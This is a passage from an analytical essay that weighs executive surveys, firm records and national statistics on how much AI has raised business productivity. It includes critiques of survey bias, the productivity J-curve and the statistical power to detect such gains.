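The averages also depend on how the researchers turned the answers into numbers. They counted a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. Over the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small rise and 12% a large one:

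(25% × 2.5) + (12% × 7.5) ≈ 1.5%

In this survey, 60% of firms expected no effect, a minority expected gains averaging about 4%, and a few expected a fall. The average across all firms was a gain of about 1.4%, but the typical executive expected no change.

More than half of the average comes from the 12% of executives who expected a large rise, and who weren't asked how large. If they had 15% in mind instead of the assumed 7.5%, the average would be about 2.3%. The method also caps each answer at 7.5%, even for an executive who expected AI to double sales per employee.

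Executives estimated that AI's effect on employment had been close to zero so far, but expected it to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues convert this into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, not counting any jobs at new firms. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that about two-thirds of the reduction should come from hiring fewer people. That figure comes from a follow-up question asked of part of the British panel, and only of firms that expected cuts, so it may not hold in the other three countries.

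A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under 0.5% a year. Nicholas Bloom, one of the researchers, said in a talk summarised by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) that the executives expected AI to double productivity growth, which is right only if productivity would otherwise grow by about 0.5% a year. Yotzov and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu as expecting AI to add at most 0.66% to American total factor productivity over ten years. The executives' forecast is well above his, but well below a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth every year for a decade.

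### Can the next three years be so different?

Executives expected AI's effect on their firms over the next three years to be about five times as large as the effect they had seen over the previous three. In the United States, the ratio was at least eight.

A jump of this kind is possible. The past three years began around the launch of ChatGPT, and many firms started using AI only near the end of that period, so they have had little time to gain from it. In the British panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the turn of the year.

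Yotzov and colleagues also defend the forecast by citing the panels' record on ordinary business. They argue that executives' predictions of their own firms' sales and employment growth "line up tightly" with what happened a year later, but their chart supports a weaker claim. In one set of about 36,000 sales forecasts, firms that had predicted 10 percentage points more growth than others achieved only about 5 points more. The forecasts gave some indication of which firms would grow faster, but they exaggerated the differences between firms.

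The researchers' other check compares average sales and employment growth in the panels with official statistics over about ten years. The two series match well, partly because the researchers first adjusted the survey data to have the same average and spread as the official data. The match can therefore show that the panels rise and fall with the economy, but not that executives get the level right. Neither check involves AI. Executives find out every year whether last year's sales forecast was correct, but they never find out whether their forecasts of AI's contribution were.

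British executives came to expect larger effects from AI during 2025. Between February and April, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.5% and cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.9% and cut employment by 1.4%. They may have changed their minds about AI, but the later forecasts also cover a later period, so some of the increase may only mean that executives expect more from AI in 2028 than in 2025.

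The researchers planned to repeat the survey every six months. In conference slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues scheduled the next round for May to July and added Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. No results from it seem to be public yet. If the expected 1.4% gain arrives at a steady pace, the gain reported for the past three years in the original four countries should rise from 0.29% to roughly 0.5% after half a year. If the figure is lower, the forecast could still prove right, but more of the gain would have to come later.

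Deloitte (2026), another large consultancy, surveyed British finance chiefs in July 2026. It found that 73% were more optimistic about what AI would do for their business than a year earlier, up from 59% in late 2025. This suggests that expectations kept rising, but the figure does not show whether firms' gains from AI rose too.

### Two measures of the same gain

At the end of 2025, Baslandze and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives what AI had done for their firms over the past 12 months and what they expected it to do over the next 12. The executives answered separately for several outcomes, including output per worker, revenue and total employment. The researchers used these answers to measure productivity in two ways.

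1. The *stated gain* is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. The options are bands, such as "1 to 5%" and "5.1 to 10%", and the researchers replace each band with its midpoint.
2. The *implied gain* comes from the same executive's answers about revenue and employment:

implied gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

A finance chief might report that AI raised output per worker by 5.1 to 10% and revenue by 1 to 5%, with "little to no change" in employment. The stated productivity gain is then about 7.5%, but the gain implied by the revenue and employment answers is 3% − 0%, or 3%. If the same executive had reported that AI cut employment by 1 to 5%, the implied gain would be 6%, because the firm would be earning more revenue with fewer people.

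Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”*, give the averages for both measures.

| Measure | 2025, reported | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Stated gain | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Here too, a minority of firms account for most of the gains. The median stated gain for 2025 was zero, and the median implied gain was zero in both years. The main paper's figures for implied gains in 2026, 1.62% at small firms and 2.41% at large ones, are labelled medians but are almost certainly averages, because weighting them by the number of firms gives exactly the 1.8% average.

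Both measures consist entirely of survey answers. Estrada (2026), in *CFOs believe AI is paying off. Researchers aren’t so sure—yet*, an article for Fortune, incorrectly wrote that the researchers calculated the implied gains "using actual revenue and employment data". They could not have done so for 2026, because the year had barely begun when the last executives answered. The mistake is easy to make because the paper refers to gains "implied by revenue and employment data".

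The error matters because actual revenue would be an outside check on the executives' answers. The implied gain can only show whether those answers agree with each other, and on average they do not. If AI raises output per worker by 1.8% and the number of workers hardly changes, the firm has about 1.8% more to sell, and its revenue should rise by about as much unless it cuts its prices or fails to sell the extra output. The executives put the rise in revenue at well under 1%.

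A comparison with *Firm Data on AI* suggests that question wording explains much of this, because executives seem to report more benefit from AI when the question doesn't mention sales. American executives surveyed for that study in November 2025 reported a gain of less than 0.3% over three years, while the finance chiefs stated a gain of 1.8% for a single year. Only 9% of the American executives in that study reported any effect on sales per employee, but at least a quarter of the finance chiefs reported a rise in output per worker. The samples and answer bands differ, but the finance chiefs' implied gain of 0.6%, which is based on revenue, is much closer to the other survey's result than their stated gain is.

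### Is the gap a delay?

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap is mostly due to delay. Staff may already finish some tasks faster but spend part of the time they save learning and testing the tools, so the benefit shows up in revenue later. This resembles the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stalls while firms adapt to a technology and then rises. John Graham, one of the researchers, told Estrada, "There is some level of delay in here for sure."

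Their main evidence is that the stated gain for 2025 and the implied gain for 2026 in the table are both 1.8%, as if one year's productivity gain became the next year's revenue gain. They find a similar match in each of the four broad sectors they examine.

But the 2026 figure is an expectation, given by the same finance chiefs in the same questionnaire. The match shows that they expect the revenue to arrive, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

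The numbers fit a one-year delay and a constant exaggeration of 1.2 points equally well. In both years the stated gain is 1.2 points above the implied gain, and the implied gain is also expected to grow by 1.2 points between 2025 and 2026, so either explanation would produce the same table.

The median firm spent about $2,000 on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $35,000 in 2026. If revenue rises in 2026, the cause could be this extra spending rather than the productivity gains that executives saw in 2025.

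The obvious alternative explanation to delay is optimism. Graham acknowledged to Estrada that finance chiefs may be "just optimistic about all the potential", and the paper lists optimism among the limits of survey data. Surveys by PwC and McKinsey give this explanation some support. PwC's chief executives expected more profit from generative AI than they later reported. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% said it had, according to Tinkoff and colleagues. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both McKinsey surveys, so a change in respondents does not explain it. These forecasts were about profits and jobs, not revenue, but they were also about the effects of AI in particular.

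Baslandze and colleagues show that the finance chiefs' forecasts of ordinary revenue, prices, wages and costs from 2022 to 2025 were close to the later results when averaged by sector. That is a good reason to trust their forecasts of next year's revenue, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how much of it AI will bring in.

A third possibility is that executives took "output per worker" to mean how quickly people get through their tasks. AI may let someone write a report in two hours instead of three, but if the firm needs only one report, it has nothing more to sell this year or next.

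The simplest way to help decide between these explanations is to ask the finance chiefs at the end of 2026 how AI affected their revenue and employment over the past 12 months. An implied gain near 1.8% would fit the delay explanation, while a gain still near 0.6% would be strong evidence against a one-year delay. Any figure below 1.2% would mean that a no-change forecast had been more accurate than the finance chiefs' own.

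Even 1.8% wouldn't be conclusive, because of the extra spending and because executives can be optimistic about last year's revenue as well as next year's. A stronger test would follow individual firms. Suppose two firms spent the same amount on AI in 2026, but only one had reported a large productivity gain for 2025. If the delay is real, the firm that reported the gain should have faster growth in sales per employee in 2026, on average over many such pairs. The researchers already ask firms for their total revenue and headcount, so they could measure this growth without relying on anyone's opinion of what AI did.

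Waiting longer would also help test whether revenue gains are only delayed. If they are, the gap between the two measures should close once AI's yearly gains stop growing. The gap will remain if executives are exaggerating or if the time saved never turns into sales. Proponents of the delay explanation should say now how long the delay can last, because otherwise they can dismiss every disappointing year as part of the delay. So far, the survey does not support delay any more than exaggeration.

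### More productive people, unchanged profits

McKinsey's 2026 survey shows a similar gap, but between individuals and companies. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 80% of respondents say AI has improved their own productivity, while 37% say it has contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes). The profit figure has hardly changed since 2025.

The two percentages have slightly different bases. McKinsey asked about personal productivity only if respondents used AI in their own work, as about 1,490 of the 1,719 did, so the 80% is about 69% of everyone surveyed. At least roughly a third of all respondents still say AI makes them more productive but do not credit it with any profit.

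They may well be right on both counts. The personal question listed experiences to tick and didn't ask for amounts, so someone who saves ten minutes a week can truthfully tick "improves my productivity", and so can someone who saves ten hours. Profit depends on how the organisation uses the time. At a company with $30 million in wages and $10 million in operating profit, for example, AI might save the staff 2% of their working time. If the company can manage with 2% fewer paid hours, it saves $0.6 million and its profit rises by 6%, before the cost of the AI. If the staff spend the time on work that neither raises revenue nor cuts costs, profit falls by the cost of the AI, but they would give McKinsey the same answer.

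Time saved on one step of a job can also be lost waiting for the next. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time still has to wait for the client to read it. If every law firm drafts faster, competition may push down fees until clients get most of the benefit.

Gains within a department can be too small to see in the company's results. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41% reported that it had lowered costs there, usually by 10% or less. A 10% saving in a department responsible for 5% of a company's costs lowers total costs by half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of everything else that changes profit in a year.

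Some organisations may be making money from AI without knowing it. McKinsey's high performers, the 6% with the largest profit effects, are twice as likely as the others to have a defined process for measuring what AI brings in. Measuring may help them manage AI well, but a company that never measures the effect also has little basis for reporting one, so the 37% could be too low. It could also be too high, because a manager who has championed an expensive AI project has a reason to find a profit in it.

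The share reporting some profit from AI stayed at 37%, which is also mild evidence that productivity doesn't usually turn into profit within a year. If it did, that share should have risen, because the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI rose noticeably between the two surveys. Rising costs may have hidden part of the improvement, since one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Respondents also reported only whether there was any effect, so the 37% would not reflect larger profits at organisations that had already reported some in 2025.

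## What firm records and national statistics show about productivity

Researchers can estimate AI's effect without asking executives for their opinion, by comparing many firms that use AI with many that don't. They take sales, staff numbers and profits from accounts, tax files or payroll records. Most still use a survey to find out which firms use AI.

Well-run firms with money to spend may be more likely to choose to use AI. If those firms would have grown faster anyway, a simple comparison of firms that use AI with firms that don't would overstate AI's effect on growth.

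### American factories before ChatGPT

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied how AI's effects on manufacturers changed over time. They helped the Census Bureau write questions about AI for a mandatory 2021 survey of factories, which plant managers usually fill in. About 23% of plants used some AI, such as cameras that spot defects or software that predicts when a machine will break down. The technologies did not include large language models.

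The researchers turned the answers into an index of how much AI each plant used. A plant one standard deviation above the average had total factor productivity 1.33% lower than otherwise similar plants. Before the researchers adjusted for differences such as size and industry, plants with more AI looked more productive. The shortfall became statistically significant only when they also accounted for each plant's capital.

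Struggling plants may also have adopted AI in the hope of recovering. The researchers found that plants' earlier growth and productivity had either no relationship with AI use or a negative one. They consider this reassuring, because the usual worry is that successful firms adopt first. But they found a loss, which could arise if weaker plants adopted more AI, and a negative relationship is consistent with that explanation. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a companion paper by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that earlier productivity does not predict AI use, which makes this explanation less likely.

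Using another dataset, the researchers compared about 55,000 manufacturers in 2017 with the same firms in 2012, assuming that none used AI in the earlier year. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher by 2017 had lost about 2% of their productivity.

The gains came later, between 2017 and 2021, when manufacturers that already used AI grew faster than others in employment, sales and labour productivity. Among young plants, those with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 2% more labour productivity growth over the four years. Older firms benefited less and had also suffered larger losses, so some may not have recovered fully.

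These growth figures include only firms that were still operating in 2021. If nine of ten firms that adopt AI grow by 2% and the tenth closes, the survivors' average is a 2% gain, which omits the firm that did worst. The omission matters if AI users were more likely to close than other firms.

The paper also contains a much larger estimate, a 44% productivity loss. To get it, the researchers looked for something that affects a plant's AI use but has no other connection with its productivity, which economists call an instrumental variable. They chose whether the plant manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants without this obstacle used slightly more AI and were slightly less productive. The calculation is:

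effect of AI = difference in productivity ÷ difference in AI use

The difference in AI use was about 8%. If that means 0.08 standard deviations, the 44% comes from multiplying a productivity difference of about 5% by about 12. Any other cause of lower productivity at these plants, even one with an effect of only 1%, would also be multiplied by 12. In two groups of plants where expertise made no difference to AI use, the researchers found that it made no clear difference to productivity. That supports their method, but they apply the 44% only to the roughly 3% of plants whose AI use depended on expertise. The losses of 1% to 2% are a better guide to ordinary manufacturers.

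### The productivity J-curve and what would count against it

The productivity J-curve predicts losses followed by gains. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that firms adopting a new general-purpose technology have to redesign processes, train workers and develop software. This takes time and money but produces no immediate output that statisticians can measure.

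Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day, and it moves five of them to redesigning the work. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%, even though the five are doing useful work. A year later they return to their old jobs, and the new process lets the 100 workers make 108 units a day. Productivity is now 14% above its lowest point but only 8% above where it started. Some of the growth that McElheran and colleagues found after 2017 may be this kind of recovery.

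In the factories studied, the early losses seem to have come mostly from real disruption. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Managers at plants at least 25 years old also abandoned useful routines, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline staff. The researchers estimate that the loss of these routines explains about half of the older plants' losses. An earlier draft, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), put the share at about a third.

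The J-curve is a reasonable theory, but it is easy to misuse because a bad investment would also start with a loss. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of 809 American financial institutions, estimates that adopting generative AI cut the average bank's return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. The researchers call this "the classic signature" of a general-purpose technology at an early stage. The estimate is also suspiciously large. A bank with $10 billion of equity would lose $428 million of profit a year, which is a lot to spend on AI tools and staff, so the estimate probably includes the effects of other things that happened to these banks.

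Several findings would count against a J-curve for AI:

- Firms that adopted AI four years ago are doing no better, compared with similar non-users, than firms that adopted it last year.
- Firms that spend almost nothing on training and reorganisation have losses as large as those that spend heavily. The losses would then be hard to describe as investment.
- The recovery disappears when researchers include the firms that closed.
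- Productivity returns to where it would have been without AI and stays there.

Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain a missing productivity gain also needs to say when the gain should appear. Manufacturers that used AI by 2017 were growing faster within four years, even though many had to change physical production. Firms that adopted chatbots in 2023 have less machinery to rearrange, so it seems fair to expect gains from them by 2027. If these firms are still no more productive than similar non-users by 2030, the J-curve will be a poor explanation.

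Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, predicts before seeing the data that AI's effect on productivity will rise after adoption, possibly following an initial dip, and then level off. Agyekum plans to rank Canadian firms by how much of their payroll, before ChatGPT came out, went to jobs that generative AI could help with, and then compare their productivity. Firms could not have chosen this exposure in anticipation of ChatGPT. So far, Agyekum has run the method only on artificial data with a known answer.

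### Studies that reach the ChatGPT years

In a more encouraging study for the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro and colleagues matched a European Investment Bank survey to the accounts of more than 12,000 European and American firms from 2019 to 2024. They found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly at large firms, according to *From the firm- to the application-level*, a review of 44 firm-level studies (Castellacci, 2026).

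The gain came through capital deepening, which is an increase in capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income, a 4% gain from this increase alone requires about 12% more capital per worker. The firm has to pay for that capital, so the 4% gain overstates the rise in its profits. Capital deepening also helps reconcile the result with the factory study, because a firm can produce more per worker while producing less per unit of combined inputs.

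A 4% gain is much larger than the 0.29% that executives in four countries credited to AI over three years, averaged across users and non-users. If firms with half of all jobs had gained 4% and the rest nothing, the average would be 2%. Executives may have overlooked most of the gain, or some of the 4% may have had causes other than AI. The firms may also have taken some sales from rivals, in which case the economy gained less than they did.

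Castellacci reports that Calvino and Fontanelli studied French firms in 2018 and found that those developing their own AI were more productive, even after adjusting for which firms chose to use it. For firms that bought AI, the advantage disappeared after that adjustment. This is discouraging because many firms now buy AI instead of developing it, but the AI on sale in 2018 was far less capable than today's.

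Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied chatbots in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in outcomes between users and non-users. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a version of the same paper, reports that this result also held for heavy users, workers who reported large gains and workplaces that had invested substantially.

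Pay is an imperfect measure of output, though. Workers in the Danish study reported saving about 3% of their time on average. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, earnings would have risen by about 3%, and the researchers would have detected it. If employers had passed on half, earnings would have risen by about 1.5%, which the study could not rule out. The records are therefore good evidence against a quick change in pay or hours, but they don't show whether firms produced more.

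*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* compares AI use with financial results from 2016 to 2025. The researchers used a language model to score each company's AI adoption from 1 to 5 based on its annual report. As the score rose, profit margins first fell and then increased (a J-curve), but the researchers found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee.

This J-curve compares companies at different levels of adoption, so it does not show that individual companies lost money first and made it back later. The scoring also makes a link with profit more likely, because a company gets the top score only if AI is central to its "strategy and financial performance". A company that describes AI as central to its financial performance probably has good results. The researchers present their findings as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the profits.

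Castellacci's review also includes a study in which Chen and Stratton examined about 200 million work records from firms that adopted the AI coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor. They found moderate gains in coding activity and completed tasks, without a loss of quality, though more finished code does not necessarily lead to more sales.

| Firms or workers | Years | AI covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
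| US manufacturers | 2012–2017 | Industrial AI, before ChatGPT | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Surviving US manufacturers | 2017–2021 | Industrial AI, before ChatGPT | Faster growth in sales, jobs and labour productivity |
| European and US firms | 2019–2024 | Mostly AI from before ChatGPT spread | Labour productivity about 4% higher |
| Danish workers | To December 2024 | Chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
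| S&P 500 companies | 2016–2025 | Deep learning and generative AI together | No link with revenue per employee |
| Firms using AI coding tools | 2021–2025 | Generative AI | Moderate gains in coding activity |

The evidence for later gains comes from machine vision and similar tools, while the studies of generative AI cover too short a period to test for a J-curve. None of these results covers 2026, when more firms were trying AI agents. Records from AI companies may eventually help. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) examines how firms use ChatGPT Enterprise and recommends linking such data to output.

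### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, has looked for AI's effects in its figures for whole industries. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) ranked 19 sectors by the share of companies using AI in 2022 and called the top quarter AI-intensive. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare growth in 61 industries before and after the end of 2021.

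| Average annual growth | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–2023 | Other industries, 1998–2021 | Other industries, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.75% | 2.01% | 0.47% | −0.41% |
| Labour productivity | 2.91% | 2.99% | 1.24% | 0.02% |

For labour productivity, the calculation is:

(2.99 − 2.91) − (0.02 − 1.24) = 1.3 points a year

Labour productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew almost as fast as before, so nearly all of the apparent 1.3-point gain from AI came from a slump in the other industries. The method assumes that the AI-intensive industries would have slumped just as much without AI, which is hard to check. The estimated gain in total factor productivity is 2.1 points, of which the slump in the other industries accounts for about 0.9.

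An effect this large would also be surprising so early. Only about 5% of companies used AI in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. Even if AI users produced a quarter of output in the AI-intensive industries, their total factor productivity would have had to grow more than 8 points a year faster to raise the industry figure by 2.1 points.

When Highfill and Samuels instead ranked sectors by AI use in 2018, the estimates fell to 0.9 points for total factor productivity and 0.55 for labour productivity, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The two AI-intensive groups differ by only one sector, with finance and insurance in the 2018 group and educational services in its place in the 2022 group. A result that depends on which of these sectors is included is too fragile to show that AI raised productivity. Highfill and Samuels call their findings preliminary.

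More detailed data have not settled the matter. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* that output since 2020 had grown faster in state-level industries where more workers reported using AI. They did not find the same pattern when they used BTOS, which surveys firms rather than workers. The AI measures date from 2025 and early 2026, so some of the growth came before the AI use they measured. Industries that were already growing may have adopted more AI.

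Customers may be getting some of the benefit. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels found lower prices in AI-intensive industries, partly because of lower labour and materials costs. If AI caused the lower prices, that would help explain why executives see so little of the gain in revenue or profit.

### What firms wanted from AI and what followed

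In their paper comparing firms' predicted and actual AI use, Highfill and Samuels also tested whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI. They took firms' reasons for using AI between 2016 and 2018 from the 2019 Annual Business Survey, and compared the common reasons in each industry with that industry's later output, inputs and productivity.

According to TechInformed, firms' most common reasons for adopting AI were to improve the quality or reliability of processes, upgrade outdated processes, automate tasks done by workers and expand the range of goods or services. Only expanding the range of goods or services was clearly associated with faster growth in both labour productivity and total factor productivity. In industries where firms wanted to automate tasks, labour's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but those industries used more capital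 and fewer bought-in services.

The result about new products has some support. In a study included in Castellacci's review, Babina and colleagues found that American firms investing in AI from 2010 to 2018 grew faster mainly through product innovation. They measured AI investment using the skills on employees' CVs, so the finding does not rely on what executives said they wanted.

But the industry result could also be a coincidence. Testing four motives against two productivity measures gives eight chances to find a link. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold:

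1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

Cause and effect may also run the other way, since firms in a growing industry have more reason to launch products. Only about 3% of firms used AI in 2018, so their motives are unlikely to have driven the growth of whole industries. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis acknowledges that early adopters may have achieved some of their goals even if the data aren't detailed enough to show it.

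Executives' stated reasons for using AI therefore predict its effects poorly. If most firms in a survey say they want AI to automate work, that is not good evidence that labour will soon contribute less to growth.

### The national figures

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, but faster than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and close to the average since the late 1940s. One can therefore describe it as an improvement or as a return to normal.

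Fortune (2026) reports that in February Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the factory study, saw an AI productivity "take-off" in the latest jobs data. The government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace. If fewer people produced the same output, output per worker must have been higher than the earlier estimate implied.

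The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that AI was the cause. The revision removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of roughly 159 million, which adds about 0.25% to output per worker. Average productivity can also rise when firms hire fewer beginners, since a more experienced workforce produces more per hour, as RAND explains. Productivity growth has not sped up further since Brynjolfsson's article.

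Fortune also quotes a sceptic who saw no sign of AI in profit margins or earnings forecasts at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. The sceptic wrote that AI might follow a J-curve but also might not.

Labour productivity has grown solidly in recent years, while total factor productivity has grown little since a surge after the pandemic, according to Federal Reserve research described in the news article *Why AI is raising worker productivity*. The researchers interpret this to mean that individual employees work faster but the workforce as a whole is not necessarily more efficient. Capital deepening is a simpler explanation, since companies have been investing heavily.

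In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI is already materially affecting official American productivity figures. They base this partly on the contribution of software and software research, which include much more than AI. The Economist is more doubtful in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, because only about 13% of working-age adults use generative AI every day. If AI made 13% of working hours 10% more productive, total output per hour would rise by 1.3%, or a little over 0.4 points a year if spread over three years of adoption.

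### Could the statistics detect the gain executives expect?

American executives expected AI to raise productivity by about 2.25% over three years, or 0.75 percentage points a year. That gain would be hard to confirm from national statistics, because the standard deviation of annual growth in US output per hour since 1990 is roughly 1.5 points, twice as large.

Averaging over several years smooths out some of the variation. If each year's surprise is independent, the standard error of a three-year average is:

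1.5 ÷ √3 ≈ 0.87 points

The expected gain is smaller than one standard error, and researchers usually want at least two. Even if AI adds exactly 0.75 points a year, there is about a one-in-five chance that growth over the three years will average less than its old trend, which many commentators would take to mean that AI had no effect.

The number of years needed for a gain to reach two standard errors is:

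(2 × 1.5 ÷ annual gain)²

| Estimate of AI's effect | Gain per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's upper estimate for total factor productivity | 0.066 points | about 2,000 |
| Reported by US executives for the past three years | about 0.1 points | about 900 |
| Expected by US executives for the next three years | 0.75 points | 16 |
| Goldman Sachs's estimate for generative AI | 1.5 points | 4 |

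These figures are rough. Long averages are more reliable than the formula suggests because some swings in productivity reverse themselves, as when a jump in 2020 was followed by a fall in 2022. But the formula also assumes that economists know what growth would have been without AI. The underlying trend rose in the mid-1990s and fell in the mid-2000s, so a rise of 0.75 points would not prove that AI was responsible.

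Computers took a similarly long time to show up in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels note that about 13 years passed between Robert Solow's 1987 remark about their absence and a consensus that they had contributed significantly to growth. Statisticians also had to improve how they measured software and computer prices before economists could agree.

Comparing industries does not detect AI's effect much more reliably. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis study of AI-intensive industries, the standard error for labour productivity was 0.7 points. If AI had added 0.75 points a year in those industries, the study would have found a statistically significant effect only about one time in five. Any significant estimate would also have exaggerated the effect, because only estimates of at least 1.4 points count as significant.

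Firm records offer the best chance of an early answer. Suppose annual growth in sales per employee has a standard deviation of 20 points across firms, and researchers compare 10,000 AI users with 10,000 similar non-users. The standard error of the difference is:

20 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.28 points

A true difference of 0.75 points would then usually be detectable within a year. The Census Bureau already has firms' answers about AI and their business records, so a study of this size looks feasible. Finding similar enough non-users would be hard, because an unrelated difference in growth of less than one point could hide the whole effect or create a false one.

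## Where the errors come from

Company records can't yet show whether executives are right about AI's effects, so it helps to know whether their answers are likely to be too high or too low. Much of the variation in adoption figures comes from differences in how surveys word their questions. The remaining errors depend on who answers, how well they can judge AI's effects, and what the survey's publisher wants to sell.

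### Volunteers, clients and large firms

People who use AI have more reason than others to fill in a questionnaire about it. If p is the true share of firms that use AI, and those firms are k times as likely to answer as the rest, then:

reported share = (k × p) ÷ (k × p + 1 − p)

If 20% of firms use AI and those firms are twice as likely as others to answer a survey, about 33% of respondents will be AI users. Sending the questionnaire to ten times as many firms would not correct this error.

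A low response rate leaves more room for this bias but doesn't prove it exists. About 16% of businesses answered BTOS around the time of its first AI supplement, and about 10% during the second. If AI users were one and a half times as likely as other businesses to answer the second time, the true rate of AI use would be 13% rather than the reported 18%. If they were two-thirds as likely, it would be 25%. Nobody knows the real ratio, but interest in AI probably has little to do with who answers, because the Census Bureau invites businesses to a general survey of business conditions. The same applies to the central-bank panels.

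When people know a survey is about AI, those whose organisations use it may be more likely to answer. But this alone is unlikely to explain the 88% adoption rate McKinsey reported. Even if organisations that use AI were five times as likely to answer as others, the true rate among those McKinsey approached would still be 59%.

Surveyors who recruit through their own contacts or clients add another bias. Companies that hire consultants or buy business software tend to have money for new projects, often including AI. The research organisation METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, acknowledges this problem in its survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. METR recruited them through the code-sharing site GitHub, university directories, X and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

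Response rates can also depend on the denominator. For the special study of AI by Baslandze and colleagues, 602 members of the CFO Survey's panel answered, which is 24% of the roughly 2,500 people on the panel, or 45% of the roughly 1,330 who had taken part at least once in 2024 or 2025.

More than a fifth of the firms in that study have at least 500 employees, while fewer than 1% of American firms have at least 250. The researchers correct for this in their economy-wide estimates, but many of their main results describe the average firm in the sample. Overrepresenting large firms usually raises the measured adoption rate, but it can lower other figures, such as AI spending per employee, which is higher at small firms.

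These biases distort the levels a survey reports more than the measured accuracy of its forecasts. If the chief executives who answer PwC's survey are unusually keen on AI every year, their keenness inflates both the forecast and the later result, so it is a poor explanation for a 12-point shortfall between the two. A report is less trustworthy if it gives the number of respondents but doesn't explain how the surveyor found them or how many people it invited.

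### Impostors in paid panels

Market research companies keep lists of people who answer online questionnaires for money. A researcher who wants to survey executives can pay to reach the members who say they are executives. Because few people are executives, even a small share of members lying about their jobs can make up a large share of this group and distort the results.

Suppose a list has 1,000 members and 10 of them are executives. When asked, all 10 say they are executives, and so do 40 of the other 990 because they want the fee for taking the survey. Only about 4% of the non-executives lied, but those 40 make up 80% of the people who get the questionnaire.

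In paid online surveys of narrow groups, up to 80% of respondents can be impostors who don't belong to the group, according to a 2017 study by Chandler and Paolacci that Yotzov and colleagues cite. The share should be much lower when a panel company checks job titles.

Impostors who guess pull survey results towards the middle. Suppose 80% of respondents are impostors who say yes to half of all yes-or-no questions. The survey would report that AI had raised profits at 42% of firms if the true share among the real executives' firms were 10%, and at 58% if it were 90%. Large effects of AI on whole firms still seem to be rare, so guessing probably makes surveys overstate how common they are.

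The American and British central-bank panels avoid most of this by checking who their members are and not paying them. The Bundesbank draws its sample from Germany's business register, and Macquarie University checks its Australian answers for signs of falsification. The most reassuring evidence is that British panel members report sales and staffing figures that closely match their companies' annual accounts, a match that an impostor would find hard to fake.

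Paying respondents does not by itself make a survey unreliable. METR paid about 70% of its respondents, $200 on average, and removed 10 of the original 359 because their answers had too many contradictions or other problems. But a report on "1,000 senior executives" should state where the surveyor found them, whether it paid them, and whether anyone verified their jobs.

### Executives and their employees disagree

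In December 2025 Yotzov and colleagues asked roughly 3,000 American workers their questions about AI's effects. The workers expected AI to increase the number of jobs at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives in the four countries expected a cut of 0.7%. The gap is wider when only American executives are counted.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | US executives | US employees |
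|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Sales per employee | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Total sales (the two effects added together) | about +1.1% | about +1.4% |

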